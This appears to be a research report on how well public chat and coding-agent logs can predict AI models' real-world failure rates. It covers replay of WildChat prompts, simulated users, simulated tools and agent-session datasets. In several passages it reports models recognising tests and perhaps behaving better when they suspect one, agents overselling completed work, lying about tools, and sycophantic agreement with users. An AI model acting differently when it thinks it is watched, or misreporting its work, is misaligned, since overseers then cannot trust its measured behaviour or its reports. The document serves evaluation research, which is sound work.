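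The same experiment revealed a problem for replay. Every judge rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, apparently because of how that model writes. The model that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judges' scores across all sessions. When Li and colleagues had each judge replace the last one to nine messages with its own text, as in a replay, the original model still accounted for 8 to 11%.

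The old GPT replies in a WildChat prefix could affect models' suspicions in the same way. Testers can avoid this by using only opening messages, and they would lose fairly little, since most WildChat conversations have only one turn.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate real transcripts for realism. It sometimes confidently labelled WildChat conversations as tests. They then showed it pairs of real transcripts and told it that one in each pair was a test. It tended to choose WildChat conversations with harmful requests and chose ordinary coding sessions least often. WildChat conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations fell in between. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

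Kissane and colleagues sent the opening messages of harmful WildChat conversations to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models are known for often saying that they suspect a test, but they did so in only about 1% of cases.

If a model voices suspicion that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the effect on its overall score is small. Suppose 600 of 10,000 WildChat prompts are harmful and the model voices suspicion in 1% of its replies to those, or six replies. If it fails in 100 replies and would have failed in those six without the suspicion, its true failure rate is 1.06% instead of 1%. But if the tester is counting only help with violent crime, and the model fails in just ten replies, six hidden failures would raise the count to 16. The model may also act on suspicions that it doesn't write down.

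Recognition is a much bigger problem for Petri. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models a Petri audit next to a real WildChat conversation and asked which was more realistic. GPT-5.5 chose the audit in 1% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14%. Rewriting the auditor's messages with feedback from the tested model raised these figures to 6–26%.

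The content of a test conversation gives it away more than the wording of its messages. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, the auditor could use a model that imitated WildChat users' prompts. Judges then picked the audit's opening message as the real one 47% of the time, up from 23%, but the full conversations looked no more realistic. The judges still noticed the harmful subject and the suspiciously tidy story. When they mistook a real WildChat conversation for the test, they also often cited its harmful subject, but rarely a tidy story.

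These pairwise results depend on the order of the transcripts. In *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*, Menon reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a synthetic transcript over a WildChat one 30 to 43 percentage points more often when the synthetic one came second. For Claude Opus 4.5 the difference was 7 to 9 points. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable. But when the same judges rated each transcript alone, they scored every synthetic transcript below every real one, so there is little doubt that Petri audits look less real than WildChat conversations.

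Models could therefore behave better in Petri than with WildChat prompts. If some companies' models did this much more than others, the two rankings should have differed, and they hardly did among the 11 shared models. But those models all came out before the end of January 2026, and newer ones are better at spotting tests, so the agreement may not last. A tester could check for this by running a detector on every WildChat replay and calculating each model's failure rate with and without the flagged replays.

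### Training on the same conversations

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are popular for training models as well as testing them. A model trained on WildChat prompts paired with good replies might do better on those prompts than it does with real users. If some companies had trained on these datasets and others had not, the comparison would be unfair.

Several projects have used WildChat as training material. Feuer and Hegde combined WildChat prompts with newly generated replies to build Re-Wild, a public training set. Models trained on Re-Wild did better than models trained on Tulu 3, a similar set from Ai2, even though Re-Wild has only 40% as many examples. Karvonen and colleagues took most of their test prompts from WildChat and also released training data based on it. The researchers who imitated WildChat users trained one of their models on 200,000 WildChat prompts. The largest AI companies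 generally don't disclose which conversations they train on, so outsiders can't tell which of the 15 models had already been trained on WildChat.

Overlap can also affect tests unrelated to WildChat. Citing matching eight-word strings as evidence, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists WildChat among the training sets that contain prompts from well-known tests, in this case safety tests. Perhaps visitors pasted the test questions into the free chatbot to see what it would do. A company that trains on WildChat may therefore train on safety tests without meaning to.

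The best measurement of the effect comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Researchers trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, and counted how often its answers beat those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard |
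|---|---|
| None | 23.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 49.9% |

The wins more than doubled, but the improvement didn't carry over to broader tests. Training data that merely resembled the test prompts was enough to produce the effect, so removing exact duplicates wouldn't have prevented it.

That experiment measured the quality of answers. There seems to be no similar measurement of how training on WildChat changes a model's failure rate on replays of its conversations. The effect could well be smaller, because a replay has no answer key to memorize. Training could even raise the failure rate if a company used the original replies as well as the prompts, because the model would learn to imitate GPT-3.5-Turbo, including its false claims to have looked things up.

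Testers could check whether having seen the prompts in training affects a model's results by rewording them. Suppose model A fails on 80 of 10,000 original WildChat prompts and 120 of the reworded versions, while model B fails on 100 in each set. A looks safer than B on the original prompts but does worse on the reworded ones, whose wording it can't have seen before. Conversations from 2026, such as those in sharetrawl, would also avoid the overlap with training data for models that had finished training by then. But people now ask for different things, so a change in the failure rate would be harder to interpret.

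Rewording has its own drawback, because models can often detect prompts written by another model. If A behaved better because the reworded prompts seemed artificial, the test would hide the effect it was meant to reveal. The models trained to imitate WildChat users could help, since judges found their prompts much harder to distinguish from real ones than prompts from an ordinary chatbot.

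## Simulated users modelled on recorded conversations

Replay stops after one reply because the rest of the recorded conversation may no longer make sense. Suppose a tester replays the tenant's conversation from the first message, and the new model asks which state the tenant lives in instead of answering "thirty days". In the next recorded message, the tenant says that six weeks have passed and asks for a firm letter. That doesn't answer the model's question, so the model's next reply would be part of an unrealistic conversation.

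People also adapt to the chatbot they are using. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examines the opening prompts of returning WildChat users. These users typically settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five sessions, but started experimenting again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The study didn't cover follow-up messages, which probably depend on the model even more because they respond to what it wrote.

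### Prompting a model or training one

For longer conversations, testers need a simulated user that can react to the new model. The easy way is to tell an ordinary chatbot model to play the user. The alternative is to train a model on messages that real users wrote.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They trained a simulator called UserLM much as Suh and Chang did, on 384,336 English WildChat conversations, minus some held back for testing. They started from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, because models already trained as assistants imitated users less well.

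A simulator also needs information about the user it is playing, and supplying this before it writes is called conditioning. The information can be a goal, a persona such as "an impatient person who writes short messages", or a summary of the whole conversation, for example that the tenant asks about deposits, gets a letter and then doubts its citation. Naous and colleagues settled on a one-line goal because they found that a simulator with no goal can't be steered towards a task, while one given every detail just repeats what it was given.

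On a scale from 0 to 100 for ending conversations where the real person had ended them, the larger version of UserLM scored 63.5, while GPT-4o prompted to play a user scored 1.4. In another test, the assistant said it didn't know the answer to the user's quiz question and asked the user for it. GPT-4o stayed in the role of someone who wanted an answer only 39% of the time, compared with 94% for UserLM. A simulator that other researchers had trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M stayed in role 98% of the time, but scored only 21.3 for ending conversations.

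The choice of simulator had a large effect on the tested model's score. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. They may be right, but no real people did the tasks, so there are no human results to compare it with. UserLM also passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that weren't in the task. Some of the drop may therefore come from mistakes by UserLM, which is a small model.

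### Labels that give away the ending

In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of conditioning simulated users. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label multi-turn WildChat conversations with either a persona and goal or a "scenario" that summarized how the conversation went. They trained simulators to write the users' messages from these labels, and also gave the labels to a model without this training. Each simulator talked to a model trained to imitate WildChat's original chatbot replies.

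The last three columns show the share of conversations in which the user made a highly detailed request, refined a request over several messages, or complained.

| Who writes the user's messages | Turns | Words per turn | Highly detailed | Refining | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real WildChat users | 4.31 | 113 | 11.5% | 48.4% | 4.1% |
| Trained, no conditioning | 3.55 | 86 | 11.3% | 32.3% | 3.0% |
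| Prompted, persona and goal | 7.85 | 75 | 38.5% | 18.5% | 1.5% |
| Trained, persona and goal | 6.01 | 85 | 24.6% | 27.7% | 2.2% |
| Prompted, scenario | 8.62 | 68 | 41.2% | 17.8% | 1.8% |
| Trained, scenario | 7.37 | 81 | 24.5% | 28.7% | 2.4% |
| Trained, step-by-step state | 4.78 | 110 | 21.1% | 30.2% | 4.3% |

The real users' average of 4.31 turns is higher than the average for all of WildChat because the sample leaves out single-turn conversations. The simulator prompted with a persona and goal talked for almost twice as long. It also gave detailed requirements much more often than real users, who tend to work out what they want as they go. Telling a prompted simulator to stop after about four turns fixed the length, but 38.2% of its conversations still contained highly detailed requests.

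Tennenholtz and colleagues blame much of this on what they call look-ahead bias. The label comes from the finished conversation, so it contains information about what the old chatbot did later. If the tenant's label includes doubting the citation, the simulator may raise that doubt even when the new model has cited nothing.

They illustrate the effect with a shop assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations are labelled "made a purchase". A new assistant always recommends the first item, so it should succeed 80% of the time. But if the tester draws labels in their recorded proportions, the simulator still buys only 50% of the time, and the test misses the improvement.

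In general, let *z* be the label, *h* the conversation so far, *u* the user's latest message and *a* the assistant's reply. Each turn contributes a factor of

*P*(*z* | *h*, *u*) / *P*(*z* | *h*, *u*, *a*),

with both probabilities taken from the old assistant's conversations. The factor is 1 if the reply has no effect on the label. In the shop it is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and 0.625 of the true 80% is the simulator's 50%. In a longer conversation, the factors multiply.

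The proposed correction gives the simulator only information that a user could have had at that point in the conversation. One version uses traits fixed before the conversation began. Another has the simulator write a short note before each message on the user's mood, mental effort and current aim, based only on the conversation so far. This step-by-step version came closest to real users on length and complaints, as the last row of the table shows. But it still made highly detailed requests almost twice as often as real users and refined its requests much less. The tester also can no longer choose a particular ending in advance.

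Look-ahead bias probably explains only part of the problem. The simulator with no label can't have this bias, yet it also refined its requests too rarely and stopped too early. The prompted simulators did worse than trained ones with the same labels, which suggests that habits the models learned as assistants also contribute.

The most useful experiment for a safety tester is on frustration, and it used a separate collection of conversations between shoe shoppers and assistants of different styles. Between 8% and 13% of the real shoppers became frustrated, depending on the assistant. Simulators labelled "ends frustrated" became frustrated 75 to 78% of the time with every assistant, so their results were no help in judging which assistant handled people better. The researchers then gave a simulator a description of a user who starts in a given mood and loses patience quickly when misunderstood.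 That simulator became frustrated 38.6% of the time with a dry, wordy assistant but only 9.8% of the time with an empathetic one. This result is much more informative, although there was no matching group of impatient real shoppers to compare it with.

The shopping data also include an unusually terse assistant that was new to the simulator. With this assistant, real people wrote 11.7 words per turn, while a conventionally trained simulator wrote 25.4. The step-by-step version wrote 11.8 when it was also given the assistant's instructions. The WildChat experiment has no equivalent test, since its simulators talked only to an imitation of the old chatbot. How well the correction works when a WildChat simulator talks to a 2026 model is therefore still unknown.

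*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulators on WildChat to write an evaluation before each follow-up message. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* trains an assistant with one simulator, then uses a second, trained on later WildChat conversations with different chatbots, to check whether the assistant also works well with other users.

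### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

In *Real or Robotic?*, an early comparison, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave nine models the first user message and the chatbot's reply from 2,000 English WildChat conversations, and asked them to write the user's next message or end the conversation. Across 46 prompts, the models produced 828,000 responses. They continued the conversation 87 to 99% of the time and were worse than a coin toss at predicting where real users would stop.

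Twelve people who attempted the same task were better than the models at predicting when a conversation would end, but their messages were no closer to the real ones in vocabulary, meaning or style. It's hard to fault a simulator for failing to guess one person's exact words if other people can't either. A more useful test is whether a large group of simulated users behaves like a large group of real ones. The published version of *Real or Robotic?* (2026) suggests that simulated users cover only a narrow range of behaviour, because they are better at imitating people who already write like a language model.

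Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared real and simulated users as groups. They selected about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the user spent at least four turns on a single task, and gave seven simulators the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2, with a persona written to suit each task, wrote 2,102 over the same number of turns. UserLM wrote only 90, despite the advantage of having been trained on WildChat.

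The simulated users also revealed more about their supposed lives, expressed joy more often and gave much more positive feedback. Liu, Yun and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to talk to than real people, so a chatbot tested on them may look better than it is.

Simulators can write too much or too little, depending on which real conversations they are compared with. The real users in this study wrote about 21 words per turn, compared with 113 in Tennenholtz and colleagues' sample, where the simulators wrote too little. That sample probably contains more pasted documents and long prompts. A tester should therefore check a simulator against real conversations of the kind it is meant to imitate.

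Simulated users also tend to be too pleased outside the chat collections. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators as they worked through the same set of 165 tasks with AI agents. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the people, and more capable models weren't necessarily better at imitating people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), another study of agents, found that changing the simulator changes how often an agent succeeds.

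### Do simulated users push back like real ones?

A simulator could complain as often as real people do but at the wrong moments. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested this with conversations from WildChat-4.8M in which the user had stated a position and the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed it. Simulators read each conversation up to that point and wrote the next message. A model judge then labelled the real and simulated messages, counting a message as pushback if the user doubted or rejected what the chatbot had said, or insisted on their own position.

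| Who writes the next message | Conversations | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 1,777 | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1,777 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,808 | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 194 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 195 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 195 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6 |

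Real users objected more than twice as often when the chatbot disagreed with them. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator in the study, objected equally often whether or not the chatbot disagreed. The other simulators reacted to disagreement, but most of them objected far more often overall than real users did. The Claude results come from small samples, so the differences between those models are uncertain.

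Luna seems to respond mainly to whether the chatbot is right. A judge assessed the position the chatbot had taken in each conversation:

| Chatbot's reply | Real users push back | GPT-6 Luna pushes back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

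In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument. Luna, simulating the same user, was supposed to hold the mistaken belief but instead explained, as an expert would, why the argument was wrong.

The size of the headline gap depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages claimed that the chatbot had misread the request ("I meant ..."), compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. The main analysis didn't count these as pushback, but many of them insisted on the original request in other words. If a share *f* of all such messages is really pushback, the gap between Luna's difference and the real users' is

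0.148*f* − 0.122.

With *f* at zero, this gives the headline gap of about 12 percentage points. Huang thinks 0.3 to 0.5 is more realistic, which reduces the gap to between 5 and 8 points. If every such message counts, the gap disappears. The evidence that Luna reacts to correctness is more robust, because that pattern held under every definition tried.

Huang also tested two ways to fix Luna. Showing it real users' messages from similar conversations made its overall rate of pushback more realistic, but it still didn't react to disagreement. It worked better to tell Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the chatbot agreed. The difference between challenges and endorsements rose to 12 points, close to the real users' 10 in that sample. But Luna still disputed about half of the challenges that the judge considered wrong, so it hadn't stopped checking facts and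 may just have followed the instruction to react to disagreement.

There are other reasons for caution. The challenges were unusually clear, and in a random sample only 8 to 10% of real users pushed back. Models did all the labelling, and the main judge comes from the same family as Luna. When a Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge relabelled 100 conversations, the gap was close to zero, though labels from an Opus 5.5 judge showed a gap in the original direction. The study is good evidence that simulators differ and need checking individually, but weaker evidence of the exact size of Luna's gap.

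### Sycophancy and long conversations

These differences matter most for failures that depend on what the user does next, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts). A model might give the right answer at first and abandon it when the user insists, or accept a false belief and reinforce it over many turns.

A simulator like Luna would be most misleading in the second case. Suppose a new model endorses a false claim in 1,000 conversations and corrects itself whenever the user objects. At the rates in Huang's data, about 120 real users would object, leaving the false claim uncorrected in the other 880 conversations. Luna would object in about 580, leaving only 420 uncorrected. The model would seem to recover from its sycophancy about half the time, but most of those corrections would happen only because Luna knows more than a real user would.

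For the first case, Luna is less of a problem than the headline gap suggests. It challenged correct answers about as often as real users did, but challenged wrong answers much more often than they did. A tester who counted every changed answer would therefore mix sensible corrections with cases where the model abandoned a correct answer. The test needs questions with known answers, and separate counts for initial answers that were right and those that were wrong.

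An overly friendly simulated user makes a model look too good, but one that continues the conversation for too long can make it look too bad. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving in after each follow-up message. With three follow-ups, roughly the average for real users in Tennenholtz and colleagues' sample, the chance that it gives in at least once is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With seven, roughly the number from the simulator prompted with a persona and goal, it is 30%. Because these errors work in opposite directions, it's hard to correct for simulated users with a single adjustment.

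### What OpenAI's remark about further turns covers

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI say that simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement, but they give no figures and don't describe the simulated user. Later turns may have made little difference, or the simulator may have been too unrealistic to help, so their remark doesn't establish that testers can do without simulated users.

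The result is plausible for most of the 20 tracked behaviours, because a model can invent a fact, misuse a browser as a calculator or write hateful content in a single reply. Replay also covers replies late in a conversation, but not how the conversation develops.

The 20 categories don't include sycophancy in general. The closest are reinforcing delusional beliefs and encouraging emotional dependence, both of which can build up gradually. If the earlier model had already let such a conversation go wrong, replaying it can reveal a bad reply from the new model, but not whether the new model would have led the user to that point itself or stopped the process earlier.

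Replay underestimated both reinforced delusions and emotional dependence for GPT-5.4. The forecast for reinforced delusions was 3.1 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 5.2. For emotional dependence, the real rate was three times the forecast. Missing turns might be part of the reason, but replay also underestimated harassment and hate, which depend less obviously on a long build-up.

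The remark is also about OpenAI's own traffic, where a similar, recent model wrote the earlier replies. Further turns could matter more for WildChat, whose replies are much older, but a simulator trained on WildChat would have learned from those old conversations too.

Testers can partly test for sycophancy without a simulator by replaying conversations in which real users pushed back. They cut each conversation after the user's objection and check whether the new model gives in. The objection comes from a real person and fits the conversation before it. However, it challenges an answer that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 gave, which the new model may abandon more readily than its own. The test also covers only one round of pressure, so testers who want to know what happens after the fifth objection still need a simulated user or real volunteers.

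## Tool use and long tasks missing from chat collections

A WildChat record contains everything the original chatbot had to work with, because GPT-3.5-Turbo only read and wrote text. Newer models can also search the web, run commands and edit files, and what they do next depends on the results. Suppose the tenant asks a new model with a search tool whether it has checked the law. If the model runs a search, the tester has to supply the results before it can finish its reply, and the 2023 record contains none. A live search might be good enough here, although it would return today's law rather than the law in 2023.

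Coding sessions are harder to replay because each tool result depends on the state of the files at that moment, including any edits the model has made. To fix a failing test, for example, a model reads some files, runs the test, changes the code and runs the test again. In *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), a collection of coding-agent sessions described below, one request led to an average of 45.6 tool calls. A judge also needs the tool results to check a claim such as "all tests pass".

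### Where the 37-fold error comes from

Sheahan and Carroll marked six of their 19 behaviours as the most relevant to agents: misrepresenting completed work, promising background work, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report that WildChat's "raw multiplicative errors" were about 37 times larger for these six than for the other 13.

This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for the eight misalignment categories, which include all six. If 3.6× is an ordinary average, the eight errors add up to 28.8. No error can be below 1×, so the other two categories contribute at least 2 to that total, and the six average at most 4.5×. The six would then be at most 4.5 times worse than the rest.

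Sheahan and Carroll don't define "raw". The most likely explanation is that 3.6× is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme values, and that the 37 comes from ordinary averages, which a few very large errors can dominate. Williams and colleagues also appear to have used a geometric mean for their private replay errors.

A rough calculation shows that this explanation is possible. With 19 behaviours and five models there were 95 predictions, and about five of them missed by more than a factor of 11. If all five concerned the six agent-like behaviours and every other prediction was off by 2×, those five would have to be off by more than 400× each for the six behaviours to have an average error 37 times larger than the rest. That could happen if a failure never appeared in 100,000 replays but occurred in more than 200 of every 100,000 real replies. The geometric mean error for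 the eight misalignment categories would still be only about 3.9×. The 37-fold difference is therefore probably due to a few very inaccurate WildChat estimates for these behaviours, while a typical estimate was much closer.

Sheahan and Carroll also found significantly larger errors for the six behaviours when they used a likelihood score. But that score penalizes errors on common failures more heavily, and in GPT-5.4's real traffic the six were on average about six times as common as the other behaviours with published rates. Their penalty would therefore have been about six times larger even if the multiplicative errors had been equal.

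Most of these six behaviours aren't inherently hard to predict. When Williams and colleagues replayed recent private conversations on GPT-5.4, the geometric mean error was 2.2× for the six and 1.6× for the other 14 behaviours they tracked. Without calculator hacking, the one very large miss, the error for the remaining five was 1.4×. This is only one model, but the result suggests that WildChat's old, tool-free conversations are a large part of the problem.

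All the real rates in this comparison come from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of the six behaviours don't need tools. For example, a chatbot can conceal its uncertainty when answering a quiz question. Nobody has published the error in WildChat's estimates for a coding agent, and it could well be larger than the error for ChatGPT.

### A language model in place of the tools

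Williams and colleagues also tried replay on coding agents, using about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees working with Codex. They sampled uniformly from sessions for which they had the complete state of the code, so the sample may not represent all of the company's coding work.

They couldn't restore every outside system to its earlier state. Nor could they let an unreleased model act on live systems, where it might leak data or make damaging changes, the very harms the test was supposed to predict. They therefore had GPT-5.4 write the results that the tools would have returned, with four aids:

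- **The original transcript.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it can get the same result, including any error message or lost connection. This is less useful once the new model takes a different route.
- **The matching code.** The simulator gets a copy of the code from the time of the session, including files that weren't under version control. It can run many commands on this copy and return the actual output.
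- **A database of past tool calls.** Calls and results from other conversations show the simulator what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only network access.** The simulator can look up what a network request would probably have returned, but can't change anything.

To check the simulation's realism, the researchers gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared prefix and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the aids and 49.5% of the time when it used all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the researchers tested helped on its own, and the gains were cumulative.

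The result is impressive because GPT-5.4 wrote the original endings and GPT-5.5 the new ones, so the judge could also have used differences in the models' style to tell them apart. But the simulator and the judge were the same model and may share blind spots. Williams and colleagues tried to make the test harder by improving the judge's instructions as well as the simulator's over eight rounds.

A simulated tool result can also look realistic but be wrong. If the simulator reports that a test passed when it would really have failed, the new model's claim of success counts as true when it should count as false. Comparing failure rates in simulated and real sessions is a more relevant check than realism. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own coding sessions, they found misalignment rates similar to the real ones. They also forecast rates for GPT-5.5, but give no rates from after its release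 to compare with the forecasts.

### Which aids an outsider could reproduce

None of this works with WildChat, which has no tool results or code to start from. An outsider needs recorded agent sessions, and the best-documented public set is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Its sessions come from open-source developers who had installed Entire, a tool that logs their work with coding agents and publishes the logs alongside their code. By September 2026 the set held almost 18,000 sessions, with 2 million tool calls and their results.

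SWE-chat provides the original transcripts, and a tester could build a database of past tool calls from the other sessions. Each log is linked to a commit, a saved version of the code, so a tester can often retrieve the matching files. Files that the developer never saved to the public repository will be missing, including private settings that the program may need to run. Testers can read public websites only as they are now, and they can't access the developer's private services.

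Turning these records into something that runs is still difficult. *SWE-Together* (2026) started with 11,260 public sessions, 5,851 of them from SWE-chat, and ended up with 109 working tasks, or 0.97%. Its requirements were stricter than a tool simulator's because each task had to have a checkable result and an automatic test. But a tester who keeps only the sessions that can be rebuilt no longer has a random sample, and the failure rate in such a small subset could be quite different from the rate in all 11,260.

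Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried a cheaper approach on SWE-chat. They cut real sessions partway through and had a model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, write the next user messages and tool results. The model could read the transcript up to the cut but not the full code. A judge then compared each finished transcript with 30 other real sessions and picked the more realistic one in each pair. It picked the continued sessions in 42% of comparisons, the originals of those sessions in 43%, and scenarios the model invented from scratch in 29%.

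These figures don't show that a model can do without the code. The judge read the real first part of each session and the invented continuation, and 92% of the variation in realism came from differences between sessions. The comparison also used only ten sessions, and DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the writer and the judge. OpenAI's test was stricter because both endings followed the same prefix. The tested models rarely voiced suspicion, with five uncertain cases in 900 runs, but one model noticed that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

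Lim and Neo's model also steered each session towards a particular kind of misbehaviour. Their method can show what an agent does in a tempting situation, but not how often such situations arise in ordinary work.

### Mixed datasets and shared links

Some researchers add tool-use examples to WildChat instead. In the mixture that Karvonen and colleagues used, 91.3% of the transcripts came from WildChat, 5.2% from ToolACE, 2.5% from SystemChat-2.0, and 1.0% from a function-calling set named Hermes. They call the whole mixture "WildChat". The three added datasets were made for training models and consist mainly of generated dialogues, in which neither the users nor the tools are real.

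That didn't matter much to Karvonen and colleagues, who wanted varied examples rather than a failure rate. In one case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions told it to write nothing but the call. Without that rule, it said the file was missing.

The mixture is a poor choice for estimating a failure rate. Suppose a new model lies about its tools in 1% of the ToolACE and Hermes dialogues and never in the others. The overall rate would be 62 in 100,000, because those two sources make up 6.2% of the mixture. If the researchers had doubled the two sources' share, the rate would have doubled.

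Shared links come from real users of real products. *sharetrawl* includes 2,126 conversations with Manus, an agent that carries out tasks with tools, and its records have separate fields for a model's visible thinking, code and analysis. The records don't include the files the agent worked on or the state of the websites it visited, so a judge can grade what the agent said, but a tester usually can't replay the conversations. People tend to share results that are impressive or funny, and nobody asked them about using their conversations for research.

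### Real coding-agent sessions

Most coding agents leave no public logs, as *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) points out. The main exception is GitHub's cloud agent, which developers can ask to fix a problem or change code. On public repositories, anyone can read what it did.

Richards and colleagues used this to build AgentLogs, the largest of the new collections. It covers 363,624 tasks from May 2025 to September 2026, split into 635,886 sessions, each containing the agent's work on a single request. The logs contain the prompts, the model's reasoning text and 28.5 million tool calls with their results. The collection includes only repositories with at least ten stars (a rough measure of popularity), and 98.8% of the recorded runs used GitHub's own Copilot agent. At least 56.4% of sessions used Anthropic's models and at least 17.5% used OpenAI's. The model is unrecorded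 in a quarter of sessions.

AgentLogs includes failed sessions, but SWE-chat often omits them because a developer who gives up on the agent's work may never save the log. This could make agents look considerably better than they are. A model judge gave SWE-chat's sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions missing from the dataset made up 20% of all sessions, and each scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

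The developers whose logs are in SWE-chat chose to publish them, unlike those in AgentLogs, who were not asked. SWE-chat also covers more kinds of agent than AgentLogs, although Anthropic's Claude Code accounts for 69% of it. In the first release, Claude Code's share was 82.9% and Codex's was 3.6%, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). About 16% of the current sessions come from the repository of Entire, the company behind the logging tool, so one team's habits strongly influence the data.

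A third source is exports from SpecStory, a tool that saves coding chats as text files. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined 14,789 of these exports, found in public repositories, with 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat. TraceLab, by contrast, removed the prompts, tool inputs and agents' output from its 4,265 conversations before release, so a tester can't replay them.

| Source | Real users? | Real tools? | Checked against private traffic? |
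|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues' mixture | In the WildChat part | No | Only WildChat, against ChatGPT |
| *sharetrawl* | Yes | Yes, but files and outside state are missing | No |
| SWE-chat | Yes | Yes, with results | Partly, on usage but not failures |
| AgentLogs | Yes | Yes, with results | No |
| SpecStory exports | Yes | Yes | No |
| TraceLab | Yes | Yes, but inputs and outputs are missing | No |

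Even a complete log can be hard to grade. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers at the AI evaluation group Transluce found severe cases of agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Without the full code, they couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered. They counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone proved it, so the true rate may be higher. The 1.8% is also a rate per session, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's rates per reply.

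### How the public sessions compare with private use

The closest thing to a validation is Baumann and colleagues' comparison of SWE-chat with figures Anthropic had published about Claude Code. The agent's turns were broadly similar in length, with a median of about 20 seconds in SWE-chat. But the agent in SWE-chat stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported. So agreement on one measure of use doesn't guarantee agreement on another, let alone on how often agents misbehave.

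*Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, studied a sample of traffic from Microsoft's GitHub Copilot in June 2026, with 3.2 million users and 761 million calls to language models. Richards and colleagues put the number of user turns in that study at 95.1 million, which gives about eight model calls per turn, and nearly every model call came with a tool call. SWE-chat is very close to this, with almost nine tool calls per user prompt. AgentLogs has about 46 per request, probably because developers give its cloud agent larger jobs and leave it to work alone. On this one rough measure, SWE-chat looks more like everyday Copilot use than AgentLogs does, even though SWE-chat is small and dominated by another company's product.

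Neither comparison involves failure rates, and Williams and colleagues say that agentic settings need their own validation. GitHub is well placed to provide it because its cloud agent works on both public and private repositories. The company could run the same judge on random samples of public and private sessions and publish only the failure rates for each. That would show how well public sessions represent private ones, without the errors that replay and simulated tools add.
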